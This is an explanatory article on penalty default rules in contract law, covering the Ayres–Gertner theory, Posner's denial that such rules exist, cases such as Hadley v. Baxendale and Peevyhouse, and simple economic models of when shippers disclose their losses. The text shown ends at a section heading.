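# Penalty default rules: whether they exist in contract law and whether they work

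## What a penalty default is and what is disputed

In contract law, a penalty default is a rule that fills a gap in an agreement with a term that at least one of the parties dislikes. That party then has a motive to raise the subject and agree on something else, which reveals information that the other party or a court lacked. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner proposed the idea in 1989, in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*. In *Regulating Opt-Out* (2012), Ayres wrote that hundreds of articles had weighed such rules against the alternatives. The idea has also spread beyond commercial contracts, to child custody and environmental regulation. Several scholars nevertheless doubt that any rule of contract law is a penalty default.

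### Gaps and the rules that fill them

Suppose a bakery orders fifty sacks of flour from a mill for next Friday without settling who carries the flour, what it costs, or what happens if it arrives damp. Every contract has gaps like these. Craswell (1998), in *Contract Law*, an encyclopedia entry on the economics of the subject, describes an imaginary "complete contingent contract" that would spell out each party's rights and duties in every possible state of affairs, and adds that no real contract does this. A court that refuses to enforce an incomplete contract still fills the gap, because its refusal means the parties owe each other nothing.

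A default rule is a legal rule that fills a gap in a contract unless the parties agree otherwise. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every American state has adopted for sales of goods, contains many of them. For example, if a bakery's contract to buy flour does not state the place of delivery, that place is ordinarily the seller's place of business, so the bakery must collect the flour there. The parties can replace this rule by writing "delivered to the bakery" in the contract. Lawyers call this contracting around the default, or opting out.

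A mandatory rule is one that the parties cannot change by agreement. American courts will not enforce a clause that makes a party in breach pay a penalty, however clearly both sides accepted it. Schwartz and Sepe (2026), who want to repeal such restrictions on commercial parties or turn them into defaults, begin with a textbook case on the point, *Lake River Corp. v. Carborundum Co.*, in which Judge Richard Posner struck down a pricing scheme that two firms had put in their contract. The vocabulary is unlucky here. A penalty clause is a term that parties write and courts refuse to enforce, while a penalty default is a term that courts supply because the parties wrote nothing. (The judge is also the father of Eric Posner, the best-known critic of penalty defaults.)

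A majoritarian default is a default set to the term most parties would have chosen. In the stock example, again from the Code, if a buyer and seller meant to conclude a sale but left the price open, the buyer owes a reasonable price at the time of delivery. Most bakeries and mills would have agreed to something close to that. Craswell gives two economic reasons for such defaults. Parties will never bother to write terms for very unlikely events, so they get the benefit of a good rule only if it is the default. For likelier events they could write their own term, but a well-chosen default saves them the expense.

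As Ayres and Gertner noticed, the word "majoritarian" is a little misleading, because the minority's preferred rule may be the better default if opting out costs the majority little and the minority a lot. Lawmakers could also fit the rule to each pair of parties, which Craswell and others call tailoring. This usually means replacing a fixed rule with a vague standard, which leads to more litigation, more mistakes and less predictable rulings.

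### The miller's shaft

The English case *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854) dominates this literature. In 1853 the crankshaft of the steam engine at the Hadleys' mill in Gloucester broke, and the mill stopped. The engine's makers in Greenwich needed the old shaft as a pattern for a new one, so the Hadleys gave it to the carriers Pickford & Co., whom Baxendale represented in the lawsuit. The carriers were slow, so the new shaft came several days late, and the Hadleys sued for their lost profits. A jury awarded them damages, but the Court of Exchequer ordered a new trial. It held that a party in breach is liable for two sorts of loss: loss that follows from the breach in the usual course of things, and loss that both parties can reasonably be supposed to have had in mind when they made the contract. The Hadleys' lost profits were neither, because most millers who send off a shaft do not have a mill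 standing idle without it (they may own a spare), and the judges reasoned as if the carriers knew only that they were carrying a mill's broken shaft and that the senders were its millers. In the printed report of the case, however, a servant of the mill tells the carriers' clerk that the mill has stopped, which has puzzled readers ever since.

Under the Hadley rule, a party in breach does not owe unusual losses it had no reason to foresee. The rule is a default because a miller and a carrier can agree that the carrier will bear the cost of a stoppage. In principle the miller may not need a special clause. If he tells the carrier before the deal that the mill is stopped, the loss becomes one that both sides had in mind. Economists were drawn to the case because the same act informs the carrier and changes the legal result.

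### The argument of 1989

Before Ayres and Gertner, scholars writing on the economics of defaults mostly asked which term the parties would have chosen had they thought about it. Ayres and Gertner asked why parties leave gaps in their contracts, and found two kinds of reason.

One reason parties leave gaps in contracts is cost. Drafting takes time and lawyers, and a term for a remote mishap may cost more than it is worth. The majoritarian answer is sensible for such gaps.

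Contracts can also have gaps for strategic reasons. Sometimes one party knows something relevant to the deal that the other party or the court does not. This informed party may leave a gap on purpose, even though a better contract would make the deal worth more in total, because discussing the missing term may also change how the two sides divide the gains. A miller who explains how badly he needs the shaft may get quicker carriage but a much higher bill, so he may prefer to keep quiet. In such cases, a default that suits the informed party gives it even less reason to speak. Ayres and Gertner concluded that the law should instead fill the gap with a term the informed party dislikes, so that this party has to bring the matter up. Craswell, like some others, also calls such rules "information-forcing".

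The missing information may be about the law itself. In Craswell's illustration, the legal remedy for breach is a small payment, and the seller knows this, but the buyer believes it is a large one. The buyer may then take out too little insurance against a breach. He also won't ask for the larger remedy, even if both sides would be better off with it, because he thinks he already has it. If the default is instead a large payment, either it stays in force and the buyer's belief is correct, or the seller asks for a smaller one and the buyer learns from the request that the remedy will be smaller than he thought. In the miller's case, the information is about a party's circumstances. It can also be information that a court would otherwise have to find out afterwards, when the parties could have written it down briefly beforehand.

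Ayres and Gertner offered several rules as examples.

- The Hadley rule denies an unusually vulnerable party its unusual losses, and so gives that party a reason to mention them.
- Under the Code a court will supply a missing price but will not enforce a sale of goods for which the parties have stated no quantity. Ayres and Gertner called this a "zero-quantity" default, and argued that the parties can name a quantity far more cheaply than a court can reconstruct one.
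- More broadly, courts at common law refuse to enforce agreements that are too indefinite, which gives both sides a reason to finish the drafting.
- Under contra proferentem, the doctrine that an ambiguous contract term is read against the party who drafted it, a drafter has a reason to write clearly.
- Where the buyer of a house backs out and the listing contract does not settle the broker's commission, they argued for a rule against the broker, who makes such contracts for a living and knows the law better than the seller does.

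### Separation and pooling

An example with invented figures shows what the Hadley rule might accomplish. Ten people each send a shaft by the same carrier, and each shaft has a 10% chance of arriving late. Nine of the senders own a spare and would lose $5 from a delay. The tenth has no spare and would lose $105. For an extra $2, the carrier can use a faster route that halves the risk of delay. The faster route saves each of the nine an average of 25 cents, which is less than it costs, but it saves the tenth an average of $5.25.

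Suppose first that courts make carriers pay every loss in full. The carrier cannot tell its customers apart and pays an average of $15 for a late shaft, so it adds $1.50 to everyone's price and sends every shaft by the ordinary route. The tenth sender now has full cover at a price that suits an average customer, so he has no reason to mention his idle mill. The nine others each overpay by a dollar and might object, but not if haggling costs more than that. Everyone accepts the same term and the carrier learns nothing about individual customers, which economists call pooling.

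Under the Hadley rule the carrier owes only the ordinary $5 and adds 50 cents to the price. The tenth sender bears the other $100 himself, so staying silent costs him $10.50 on average. If he speaks up and pays for the faster route and full cover, the cost is $7.25. He therefore speaks up, and the carrier takes special care of his shaft, while the other nine senders say nothing and ship as before. This is called separation, because different types of party choose different terms and so reveal their type. Craswell makes the general point that a rule of low damages gives buyers with much at stake a reason to speak, while a rule of high damages gives that reason to buyers with little at stake.

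The arithmetic depends on the carrier charging no more than its costs, on everybody knowing the rule, and on the parties dealing with each other individually. A carrier with no competitor nearby could hear the miller's story and charge enough to take his whole gain from telling it. If courts made carriers liable in full, a carrier could print a liability limit on the back of every consignment note. That would be a blanket opt-out, a standard clause or instruction that displaces a default in every case and so reveals nothing about any particular case.

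### Three questions

Much of the literature argues about penalty defaults as though they were a single issue. There are at least three:

1. Is any existing rule of contract law a penalty default?
2. Does such a rule in fact draw out information?
3. Is the information worth what it costs to get?

Whether penalty defaults exist and whether they work are separate questions. Contract law might have no penalty defaults but benefit from adding some, or a court might adopt a rule to make parties disclose information and find that none do. Disclosure might also achieve nothing, since, as Craswell notes, a seller with a mass business may be unable to adjust its care or prices to one buyer's circumstances. He adds that the parties bear the cost of contracting around the default, and that if they forget to do so, they are left with a term chosen because it was bad for them. He also points out that it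 is not always obvious which party is informed, so a court can penalise the wrong one.

The economist Eric Maskin drew part of this distinction in his contribution to a 2006 symposium in the *Florida State University Law Review* (Volume 33, Number 3). He wrote that he had nothing to say on the empirical question of which defaults the law prescribes, and he addressed only whether there is a theoretical rationale for penalty defaults. In the same issue, Ayres took him to be claiming, or seeming to claim, that such rules are not efficient. Ayres titled his own paper "Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults", asserting both that the rules exist and that they should.

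Other critics dispute whether penalty defaults exist. Posner's *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006) denies that they do, and Michelle Boardman's *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* describes contra proferentem as a candidate "nominated but never elected". Others dispute whether penalty defaults lead parties to disclose information. Jason Johnston argued from bargaining theory in 1990 that a party with much at stake may do better by hiding it. Barry Adler's *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale* (1999) argues that the standard account wrongly treats the losses from a breach as certain, and that a party who faces only a chance of a large loss may accept the harsh rule and say nothing. Schwartz and Scott (2016) question whether courts can write useful defaults of any kind, including penalty defaults, for parties in so many different situations.

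These positions are less absolute than some of the titles suggest. Replying to his critics in *Hadley Reprise*, Adler agreed "emphatically" that a penalty default can bring about separation, perhaps in a broad range of circumstances. He claimed only that the range is narrower than people had thought. Schwartz and Scott, however, object to much more than penalty defaults. According to Curtis Bridgeman's summary in the 2006 symposium, they think that contract law has very few default rules, and that most of what lawyers call default rules are vague standards that do more harm than good.

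## Whether any contract rule is a penalty default

In 2006 Posner dismissed penalty defaults as "a theoretical curiosity" with no examples in actual contract law. Legal scholars had by then been studying such rules for sixteen years, and about twenty articles had taken them as their central topic, according to Boardman.

Whether any contract rule is a penalty default depends on how the term is defined. One party's dislike of a rule isn't enough, because almost every default disappoints somebody. A mill that hoped to overcharge, for example, dislikes the rule that the buyer owes a reasonable price. There are three stricter tests. Under a purpose test, a rule qualifies if the judges or legislators who made it wanted to draw out information. Under a majority-preference test, it qualifies if most parties in that position would have chosen a different term. Under an effect test, it qualifies if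 it gets people to disclose information, whatever its makers intended. Much of the disagreement between Posner and Ayres is about which test to use.

### Posner's argument

Posner starts with the order in which a court works through a contract case. As Boardman reports his scheme, the court has five stages to complete before it can award damages:

1. It checks that the parties followed the formalities for making a contract.
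2. It checks that they really consented.
3. It determines what the contract says.
4. If the contract has a gap, it applies a default rule.
5. If a party has violated a term, it awards a remedy.

On this scheme, courts use default rules only at the fourth stage, which excludes several of Ayres and Gertner's examples. A law that makes certain agreements unenforceable unless they are in writing determines which agreements a court will enforce, rather than filling a gap in them. Rules for interpreting unclear language apply before the fourth stage, while the court is still working out what the parties agreed to. Posner put contra proferentem among these interpretive rules, which Boardman considers a mistake.

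The rules that remain look majoritarian. Posner accepts, for example, that the Code's reasonable-price rule is a default, but denies that it penalises anyone. The same is true of the rule on place of delivery and the rule that buyer and seller perform at the same time.

He also argued that a rule is not a penalty default merely because it gets people to reveal information. Majoritarian defaults do that too, because parties with unusual preferences reveal them when they ask for something else. A bakery with no van has to ask the mill for delivery, and in asking it reveals that it has no van. Nobody thinks the Code's drafters made the seller's premises the default place of delivery to find out which bakeries lack vans. If drawing out information were enough, almost any default would be a penalty default, and the term would not distinguish one kind of default from another.

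Given these points, few rules could be penalty defaults. Such a rule would have to fill a true gap in the contract, most parties would have to prefer some other term, and its purpose would have to be to make parties reveal information. Each rule on Ayres and Gertner's list has a more ordinary possible explanation, and Posner's thesis holds if those explanations are sufficient.

The five stages are not cleanly separate, though. Posner himself acknowledged that presumptions about interpretation are arguably analytically the same as default rules. Boardman adds that courts often have work to do between finding a gap and filling it. A court has to look into the market before it can turn an open price into a figure. Under the Hadley rule, the court has to decide whether the carrier could have foreseen the loss, which is neither interpretation nor the insertion of a term. The scheme is a fair description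 of an ordinary lawsuit, but it is a weak basis for ruling out a default merely because a court reached it at stage three.

### Ayres's reply

Ayres (2006), in *Ya-Huh*, mostly rejected Posner's tests. He preferred a broad definition of a default, so that lawmakers and scholars could ask of any rule that parties can displace whether its effect on information is the best justification for choosing it. The lawmaker's intent does not matter to that question, and it matters little that a court applies the rule while interpreting a contract. Ayres argued that if courts interpret contracts predictably, parties will contract around the interpretation just as they would contract around a statute. For example, a mill that knows courts will read "about fifty sacks" as anything from forty-five to fifty-five can write "exactly fifty".

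Ayres also questioned the majority test. Behind a veil of ignorance, before knowing which position they will occupy in a deal, most people would favour a rule that stops an untypical few from strategically hiding what they know, he argued. From far enough back, he wrote, all information-forcing rules are majoritarian, and the dichotomy between majoritarian and penalty defaults is false. This argument would stop Posner from disqualifying a rule by showing that it is majoritarian, but it would also mean that the word "penalty" no longer distinguishes some defaults from others.

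Ayres thought lawmakers could most plausibly design a penalty default where one side knows the law, or the exact terms of the contract, better than the other because it makes the same deal repeatedly. He preferred these cases to ones like Hadley v. Baxendale, which concerned the carriage of a mill shaft. A retailer or an insurer is more likely to learn a legal rule than a customer who deals once, and the straightforward solution is to set the default against the side that knows more.

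Posner and Ayres had disagreed before. In 2003 Posner published an article asking whether three decades of economic analysis had succeeded or failed in explaining contract law. Ayres replied that this was a straw man, because predicting the content of existing doctrine had been a project of earlier decades and modern scholars were doing something else. If Ayres was right, Posner's 2006 thesis that contract law has no penalty defaults could be true and do little damage to a theory about which defaults the law ought to have. But Ayres and Gertner had also offered actual rules as examples, and those can be checked.

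### The Hadley rule

Ayres and Gertner read the Hadley rule as a penalty on the miller with the idle mill. Posner's thesis requires the rule to be majoritarian, and the example of the ten senders supports it, since nine of them are content with the ordinary measure of damages and never contract around it.

Ayres largely conceded this point. Boardman quotes him as acknowledging that Hadley "is not the cleanest example of a penalty default", because most parties may expect only average losses and so have no reason to avoid the term. He argued instead that most people behind a veil of ignorance would want a rule that discourages the unusual miller from keeping quiet.

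Whether the rule in *Hadley v. Baxendale* is a penalty default depends on how many senders had idle mills, and nobody counted them. If eight in ten did, the rule would fill most contracts with a term the senders would rather replace. The judges in 1854 supposed that idle mills were uncommon. If they were right, the rule is majoritarian, because it supplies the term most parties would prefer.

The evidence that the court in Hadley v. Baxendale intended a penalty default is mixed. The judgment rested mainly on a guess about what usually happens when a miller sends off a shaft. But Baron Alderson, who delivered it, also said that if the carriers had known of the special circumstances, the parties might have agreed on special terms about damages, and that it would be unjust to deprive them of that chance. This is close to Ayres and Gertner's 1989 argument, but Alderson was concerned with fairness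 to a carrier who had never had an opportunity to price the risk, while Ayres and Gertner wanted to encourage future millers to disclose their circumstances.

Hadley fits the definition awkwardly in another way. Boardman points out that scholars who discuss the rule picture the miller telling the carrier that the mill has stopped, not contracting around the rule with a clause on damages. Once he has told the carrier, the rule itself gives him the larger sum. In her words, the rule is "meant to be fulfilled". Someone strict about the definition could say that no party opts out here, because the miller only moves from one branch of the rule to the other. A test of effect can ignore this point, since the carrier learns about the mill either way.

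The best-known example is therefore a majoritarian default that may also lead a minority of parties to disclose information. That disclosure would be useful, but it would not refute Posner.

### The missing quantity

Section 2-201 of the Uniform Commercial Code is a statute of frauds, a type of law that requires written evidence of certain contracts to prevent false claims that a contract was made. It covers sales of goods for $500 or more. With some exceptions, courts will not enforce such a sale beyond the quantity shown in the signed writing, so if the writing shows no quantity, the buyer usually cannot enforce the contract.

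Ayres and Gertner have a far stronger case for calling the zero-quantity rule a penalty default than they do for Hadley, because most parties clearly would not choose it. A bakery and a mill that agree on a sale of flour do not want the quantity to be zero.

Posner's scheme classifies the rule as a formality at the first stage. On this view, the court declines to enforce an agreement that lacks the required evidence, rather than filling the blank with zero. Ayres can reply that the parties are free to escape the result by writing a number, and that a refusal to enforce still fixes what they owe each other, which is nothing. The choice of description determines how the rule is classified but little else, because the bakery has the same incentive to write "fifty sacks" either way.

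Who lacks the information matters more. In Hadley, one party knows something the other does not. The bakery and the mill usually both know how much flour they discussed, but the court does not. Ayres and Gertner's theory covers that case too, and a statute against invented contracts has a similar purpose. It requires evidence in advance because evidence gathered afterwards is unreliable.

The rule probably changes less than this suggests. A mill has to know how many sacks to load, so most parties would state a quantity even if the Code did not mention it. The sanction also falls on whichever side later wants to enforce the deal, whereas in the miller's case it falls on the better-informed side. A buyer who suspects that he may want to back out therefore has no incentive to state a quantity.

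### Agreements too indefinite to enforce

Ayres and Gertner read the wider common-law rule against indefinite agreements as a penalty on both parties. The rule, which they quoted from a 1976 Illinois case against a medical school, requires the terms to be reasonably certain.

Schwartz and Scott, in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, are sceptical of most of what lawmakers have tried to do with defaults, yet they describe the rule against indefinite agreements as an information-forcing default. They explain the rule by the way courts calculate damages. Suppose a bakery agrees to buy fifty sacks of flour at $20 each, and the mill fails to deliver when the market price is $26. The standard formula is the difference between market price and contract price, so the bakery gets 50 × $6, or $300. A judge can apply this formula to flour, copper pipe or car parts without understanding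 any of those trades. If the agreement states no quantity, however, the court cannot calculate damages and dismisses the case. The rule gives future parties a reason to specify whatever the formula requires, while leaving them to choose the terms.

Posner thinks the court is asking whether there is a contract at all, which comes before any question about gaps. This is clearly the better description of some agreements. Two firms may leave terms open because they are still negotiating and neither wants to be bound yet. Refusing to enforce gives both what they intended, so for them the rule is majoritarian. Schwartz and Scott describe a newer default for agreements of this type, which a federal court in New York set out in 1987 in a dispute between an insurer and the Tribune Company. Under this default, parties who make a binding preliminary commitment and expect to negotiate further must do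 so in good faith, but neither can demand the final deal.

Other parties believe they have finished bargaining. A small builder and a homeowner who agree on "a new kitchen, good quality, fair price" may both think they have a contract, and neither would have chosen a rule that refuses to enforce it. The rule suits firms that are still bargaining but penalises people who thought they had finished. Classifying it by majority preference therefore requires knowing which group is larger, which is an empirical question.

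A proposal by the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar, which Boardman describes, shows how little separates refusing to enforce a contract from filling a gap in it. Where parties have deliberately left terms open, he would let the plaintiff enforce the deal, but with the missing terms set as favourably to the defendant as is reasonable. This rule is clearly a gap-filler, it comes at Posner's fourth stage, and plaintiffs would dislike its terms. If those terms were made gradually worse for the plaintiff, the plaintiff would eventually get nothing, which is the existing rule. It would be odd if that last step turned a default into something else. Of the five rules considered here, the existing rule of refusing to enforce has the best claim to be called a penalty default, though the claim rests on its effect, and many of the parties it is supposed to penalise are content with it.

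### The fur stole

In *Lefkowitz v. Great Minneapolis Surplus Store* (1957), a shop advertised three fur coats "worth to $100" at a dollar each, first come, first served. A week later it advertised more furs on the same terms, including a rabbit stole worth $139.50. Mr Lefkowitz was first at the counter on both Saturdays, but the shop refused to sell to him because its house rule limited the offers to women. Courts normally treat an advertisement as an invitation to bargain. The Supreme Court of Minnesota held that this one was an offer because it was clear and explicit and left nothing to negotiate. It also held that the shop could not add a condition after a customer had accepted. Mr Lefkowitz recovered $138.50 for the stole.

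Ayres and Gertner discussed the case in connection with indefinite terms. Read as a penalty default, the decision holds the shop to the unqualified words of its advertisement because the shop alone knew the house rule and could have printed it in one more line. On this reading, the next shop with such a rule will print it. On Posner's scheme, the court decided whether the advertisement was an offer and what the offer said, so it never reached a gap. Ayres's general answer, that a predictable rule of interpretation affects drafters as a statute would, applies here.

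That answer is sound, but it doesn't make the rule a penalty. Nearly every shop that prints "first come, first served" means whoever comes first, so the court supplied the ordinary meaning, and the shop with the secret condition was the exception. The judges gave no sign of any aim beyond holding an advertiser to its published words.

The coats are harder to reconcile with the penalty reading. Mr Lefkowitz recovered nothing for them because "worth to $100" did not establish their value. The shop was therefore liable on its precise advertisement but not on its vague one. That result encourages shopkeepers to describe their goods vaguely, when an information-forcing rule should encourage them to be precise.

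### The unrestored farm

In *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal & Mining Co.* (1962), the owners of an Oklahoma farm leased it to a company for strip mining. The company expressly promised in the lease to do restoration work on the land at the end, but did not do it. The work would have cost about $29,000 and raised the farm's market value by about $300. A jury awarded the owners $5,000. The Oklahoma Supreme Court cut this to $300, reasoning that the promise was incidental to the lease's main purpose and that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

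This is hard to fit to the pattern of Hadley. If the default measure is lost market value, owners who care about their land for its own sake will have to say so before they sign, but the Peevyhouses did say so. According to the dissent, the company admitted that they would not have agreed to the lease without the restoration clause. Ayres and Gertner themselves, in a passage Boardman quotes, criticized the majority for either "disingenuously creating an immutable rule" or creating a "strong" default that even the language of this lease was too weak to displace.

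Neither alternative supports the case for penalty defaults. If no wording would have displaced the rule, it is mandatory and falls outside even Ayres's broad definition, which covers only rules that parties can displace. If stronger wording would have worked, most landowners would probably still accept the term, since few would pay $29,000 to gain $300. Posner can therefore call it majoritarian.

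The decision also does little to help the next landowner reveal anything. The landowner could write into the lease a fixed sum, say $25,000, that the company owes if it leaves the land in ruins, but a judge who measures the loss at $300 may well strike this out as a penalty clause. Holding back part of the land until the company has restored the rest might be safer. Either way, the landowner needs good advice to get out of the default, because the plain promise in the Peevyhouses' lease was not enough to do so, even though it told the coal company exactly what they cared about.

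### What each test admits

The three tests produce different lists of penalty defaults. The table includes the Code's reasonable-price rule to check whether a test is too broad, since nobody in this debate defends that rule as a penalty default.

| Rule | Did its makers aim to draw out information? | Would most parties want another term? | Can it draw out information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadley rule | Partly | No | Yes, from an unusual minority |
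| No enforcement beyond a stated quantity | Partly, for the benefit of courts | Yes | Yes, though most parties would state a quantity anyway |
| No enforcement of indefinite agreements | Unclear | Depends how many are still negotiating | Yes |
| Lefkowitz | Little sign of it | No | Slightly, and in one respect the reverse |
| Peevyhouse | No | Probably not | Hardly |
| Reasonable price | No | No | Yes, from an unusual minority |

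No rule in the table passes all three tests without qualification. Anyone who requires a rule to pass all three will agree, or nearly agree, with Posner that contract law has no penalty defaults. The quantity rule comes closest to passing, but Posner excludes it because he does not consider it a default rule.

The test of effect, by contrast, admits too many rules. The reasonable-price rule passes it as easily as Hadley does, which is Posner's point about majoritarian defaults. Ayres avoids this problem by asking a narrower question, whether revealing information is the best defence for choosing the rule. The best defence of the reasonable-price rule is that it saves most buyers and sellers the trouble of writing a term, and whatever it reveals about the others is a by-product. The best defence of refusing to enforce a sale with no quantity is that the parties can supply the number and a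 judge can't. Under this version, the quantity rule and the rule on indefinite agreements count as penalty defaults, the reasonable-price rule does not, and Hadley is a matter of opinion because one can defend it either way. But classification then depends on a judgement about policy. Two scholars who agree on every fact about a rule can disagree about its best defence, and therefore about whether penalty defaults exist.

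Majority opposition to a default is also not sufficient to make it a penalty default. The implied warranty of merchantability, which is not on Ayres and Gertner's list, is an example. Schwartz and Scott recount how common-law courts created this warranty, a promise that goods are fit for ordinary use, and made sellers liable for any damage a breach caused. From the 1930s manufacturers routinely disclaimed liability for consequential damage, and then began to disclaim the warranty itself. Judged by how many parties opt out, this default is less popular than the Hadley rule. But manufacturers put the same disclaimer in every box, so a buyer who reads it may learn that he has no warranty but learns nothing about whether his particular kettle is defective.

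### Judges and the label

Case reports ought to be most informative about the test of purpose. In 2013, more than twenty years after Ayres and Gertner proposed the idea of penalty defaults, Boardman counted nine or so court decisions that directly cited it. Three were insurance cases. The other six included a class action against American Airlines that reached the Supreme Court, a dispute under the federal wage law, a case about water reclamation fees and a bankruptcy.

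A court can cite the idea without adopting it. In one of the insurance cases, in 1991, Judge Frank Easterbrook of the federal appeals court in Chicago wrote that "perhaps" one could recast the reading of policies against insurers as a duty to disclose information the customer lacks. But he noted that Wisconsin, whose law he was applying, had never suggested it saw the matter that way, possibly because it doubted that judges can tell how much information is the right amount. Judge Guido Calabresi wrote the other two opinions, in 1995 and 2003, for the federal appeals court in New York. He was the friendliest to the idea of the judges Boardman records, and he was a colleague of Ayres at Yale Law School.

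This is good evidence that American judges seldom think in these terms, but much weaker evidence about what their rules do. A court can want drafters to be clearer, and say so, without knowing the academic theory. Baron Alderson wrote more than a century before the 1989 article. Boardman notes that people may reasonably disagree about whether a court has to recognise a rule as a penalty default for it to be one. If that is required, this evidence alone leaves almost no rules in the category.

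### A reason the cases would contain few

Schwartz and Scott's account of how common-law defaults arise suggests that a search through decided cases was always likely to favour Posner. In their account, two makers of car parts bring a court a contract with a gap, and the court fills it with a rule that seems consistent with what such parties want and that decides the case. When two makers of copper pipe later bring a similar gap, the court uses the same rule if it suits them too, and so on through other trades. The process stops if a change in the economy makes the rule unsuitable, or if parties systematically contract around it, because their contracts then no longer contain the gap and courts have no occasion to apply or refine the rule. Schwartz and Scott write, "Common law contract rules are widely acceptable because they are the rules we see." A rule that has lasted must therefore be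 one that parties in many trades are willing to leave in place.

They do not discuss what this implies for Posner's thesis in that passage. If a penalty default worked perfectly, everyone would contract around it and no gaps would reach the courts. Schwartz and Scott count a default as part of the law only if courts go on using it to decide cases, so the rule would drop out of the law because it had succeeded. The penalty defaults that can last in case law are the imperfect ones, which most parties find tolerable (as with Hadley), and those like the rule on indefinite agreements, which parties obey by filling blanks. Rules in a statute can also last, because they stay on the books whether or not anyone uses them. The candidates that came out best are of these kinds. The shortage of clear examples in reported cases is therefore weaker evidence that courts never made such rules than Posner's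 title suggests.

The weak point in the argument is the assumption that parties leave a gap because they are content with the rule that fills it. They may leave it because they have never heard of the rule. A harsh default could then last for a century, penalising people without prompting them to reveal any information.

Bridgeman (2006), in *Default Rules, Penalty Default Rules, and New Formalism*, thought that the symposium in the *Florida State University Law Review* had almost entirely overlooked the larger dispute behind the debate over penalty defaults. The new formalists, whose leading representatives are Schwartz and Scott, hold that a universal set of defaults for most contracts is an unrealistic aim in principle, and worse in practice because the institutions that write the rules lack the competence to do it and interest groups influence them. If they are right, Bridgeman wrote,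 the value of decades of work on better defaults is in serious question. He thought Posner's article had inadvertently set the stage for that discussion.

Posner reads the quantity rule and the rule on indefinite agreements as conditions that parties must meet before a court will help them. Such conditions make people write down what they want, because courts won't guess it for them, and this is much of what formalists recommend for commercial parties. Ayres could accept both rules and their results, but he would describe the refusal to guess as a default of zero.

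## Formal models of when a penalised party will speak

Whether a harsh default gets the penalised party to speak depends on what that party gains and loses by speaking. Economists have mostly modelled this using the Hadley rule, with shippers who know what a late delivery would cost them and carriers who don't.

The standard version of the model, like the earlier example of the ten senders, assumes that competing carriers price at cost and that everybody knows the law. It also assumes that shippers are risk neutral, so a certain loss of 10 is as bad to them as a one-in-ten chance of losing 100. Shippers can't check how carefully a carrier handles their goods, so they can't buy better handling, and the carrier takes care only because it has to pay for delays.

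### A shipping market in figures

Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of shippers lose 100 from a delay and the other 20% lose 1,000. One delivery in ten arrives late, but a carrier can cut this to one in twenty by spending 10 on extra care. A shipper who wants special terms spends time and effort worth 10 explaining his situation and agreeing on them. The basic cost of carriage is the same for everyone, so the prices below cover only care and compensation.

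The first case is the Hadley rule, modelled as a limit of 100 on what a silent shipper can recover. The carrier expects to pay a silent shipper 10% of 100, so it charges 10. It takes no extra care, because that would cost it 10 and save it 5. A low-loss shipper pays 10 and is fully covered. A high-loss shipper who stays silent also pays 10, but he bears the remaining 900 of any loss himself, which is 90 on average, so his total cost is 100. If he speaks, the carrier has 1,000 at risk and takes the extra care. It charges him 10 for the care and 50 for the compensation it expects to pay. Disclosure costs him another 10, bringing his total to 70, so he speaks.

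Now suppose courts award every shipper his whole loss. A late delivery causes an average loss of 280 across all shippers. The carrier expects to pay 28 per customer without extra care, or 14 with it, so it takes extra care with everyone's goods and charges 24. A high-loss shipper then pays 24 for cover that costs the carrier 60 to provide, so he has a strong reason not to reveal that his loss would be high.

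The low-loss shippers might leave this pool. One of them can spend 10 in time and trouble to ask for a limit of 100 and a price of 10, for a total of 20 instead of 24. If they all do this, the carrier can infer that every silent customer is a high-loss shipper and will charge those customers 60. As Adler notes, low-loss shippers stay in such a pool only if opting out costs them more than it saves, which here requires a disclosure cost above 14. At a cost of 10, full compensation also reveals each shipper's type, but four shippers in five have to speak instead of one in five.

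The table gives the expected cost per shipper, including the cost of disclosure.

| Rule and behaviour | Low-loss shipper | High-loss shipper | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 100, high-loss shippers speak | 10 | 70 | 22 |
| Limit of 100, nobody speaks | 10 | 100 | 28 |
| Full compensation, nobody speaks | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Full compensation, low-loss shippers opt out | 20 | 60 | 28 |

With these figures the Hadley rule does best, provided the high-loss shippers do speak. The Harvard legal scholars Bebchuk and Shavell published a formal model of the rule in 1991 and worked out when it would fail. If disclosure is so expensive that nobody speaks, full compensation is better, because it leads the carrier to take care in proportion to everything at risk. They also found that the Hadley rule can make people speak when it would be cheaper overall for them to stay silent. Suppose disclosure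 costs 30. A high-loss shipper still speaks, since 90 is less than 100, but the average cost rises to 26, compared with 24 if everyone stayed silent under full compensation. He speaks because he would get no extra care otherwise, although under full compensation he would have had it without asking.

### The disclosure condition

In general, a penalised party speaks if its gain from a suitable term is larger than the increase in price plus the cost of disclosure. Let U be the expected loss that a shipper bears himself if he stays silent, and U′ the loss he still bears after speaking. Let P and P′ be the prices he pays before and after, and c the cost of disclosure. He speaks if

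U − U′ > (P′ − P) + c

For the high-loss shipper under the Hadley rule this is 90 − 0 > 50 + 10, which leaves him 30 better off.

Insurance contributes nothing to that 30. A risk-neutral shipper values cover at exactly what it costs to provide, and without extra care the carrier would have to charge 100 for full cover. Adding the 10 for disclosure makes 110, which is worse than silence. His gain comes entirely from the extra care, which costs 10 and prevents 50 of expected loss. If a carrier loads all its goods into the same hold and can't treat one crate better than another, he has no reason to speak. (A real miller, who might go bankrupt, would probably pay something for the insurance alone.)

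Real shippers' potential losses also vary more widely than a model with two types allows. If losses range from 100 upwards, the condition sets a threshold of 400 for speaking. Extra care is worth its price to anyone who would lose more than 200, but only those who would lose more than 400 gain enough to cover the cost of asking. The rest stay silent and ship on ordinary terms. Adler makes the general point that when types lie along a continuum, even a successful penalty leaves some of them pooled.

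Separation may improve buyers' decisions about whether to buy, as well as the care taken. Craswell mentions that a price reflecting the true risk lets buyers judge whether the purchase is worth making. Adler has an example of a package worth $100 where it is and $110 at its destination. If the care and the risk of loss together cost more than $10, the package should not be shipped. But if the carrier has to insure everything in full and pools this package with cheap ones, the blended price may be low enough that the owner ships it anyway.

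Most objections to the standard model concern the increase in price. Johnston and Adler each found a reason why the increase might be larger than the cost of serving the shipper who speaks.

### Carriers with market power

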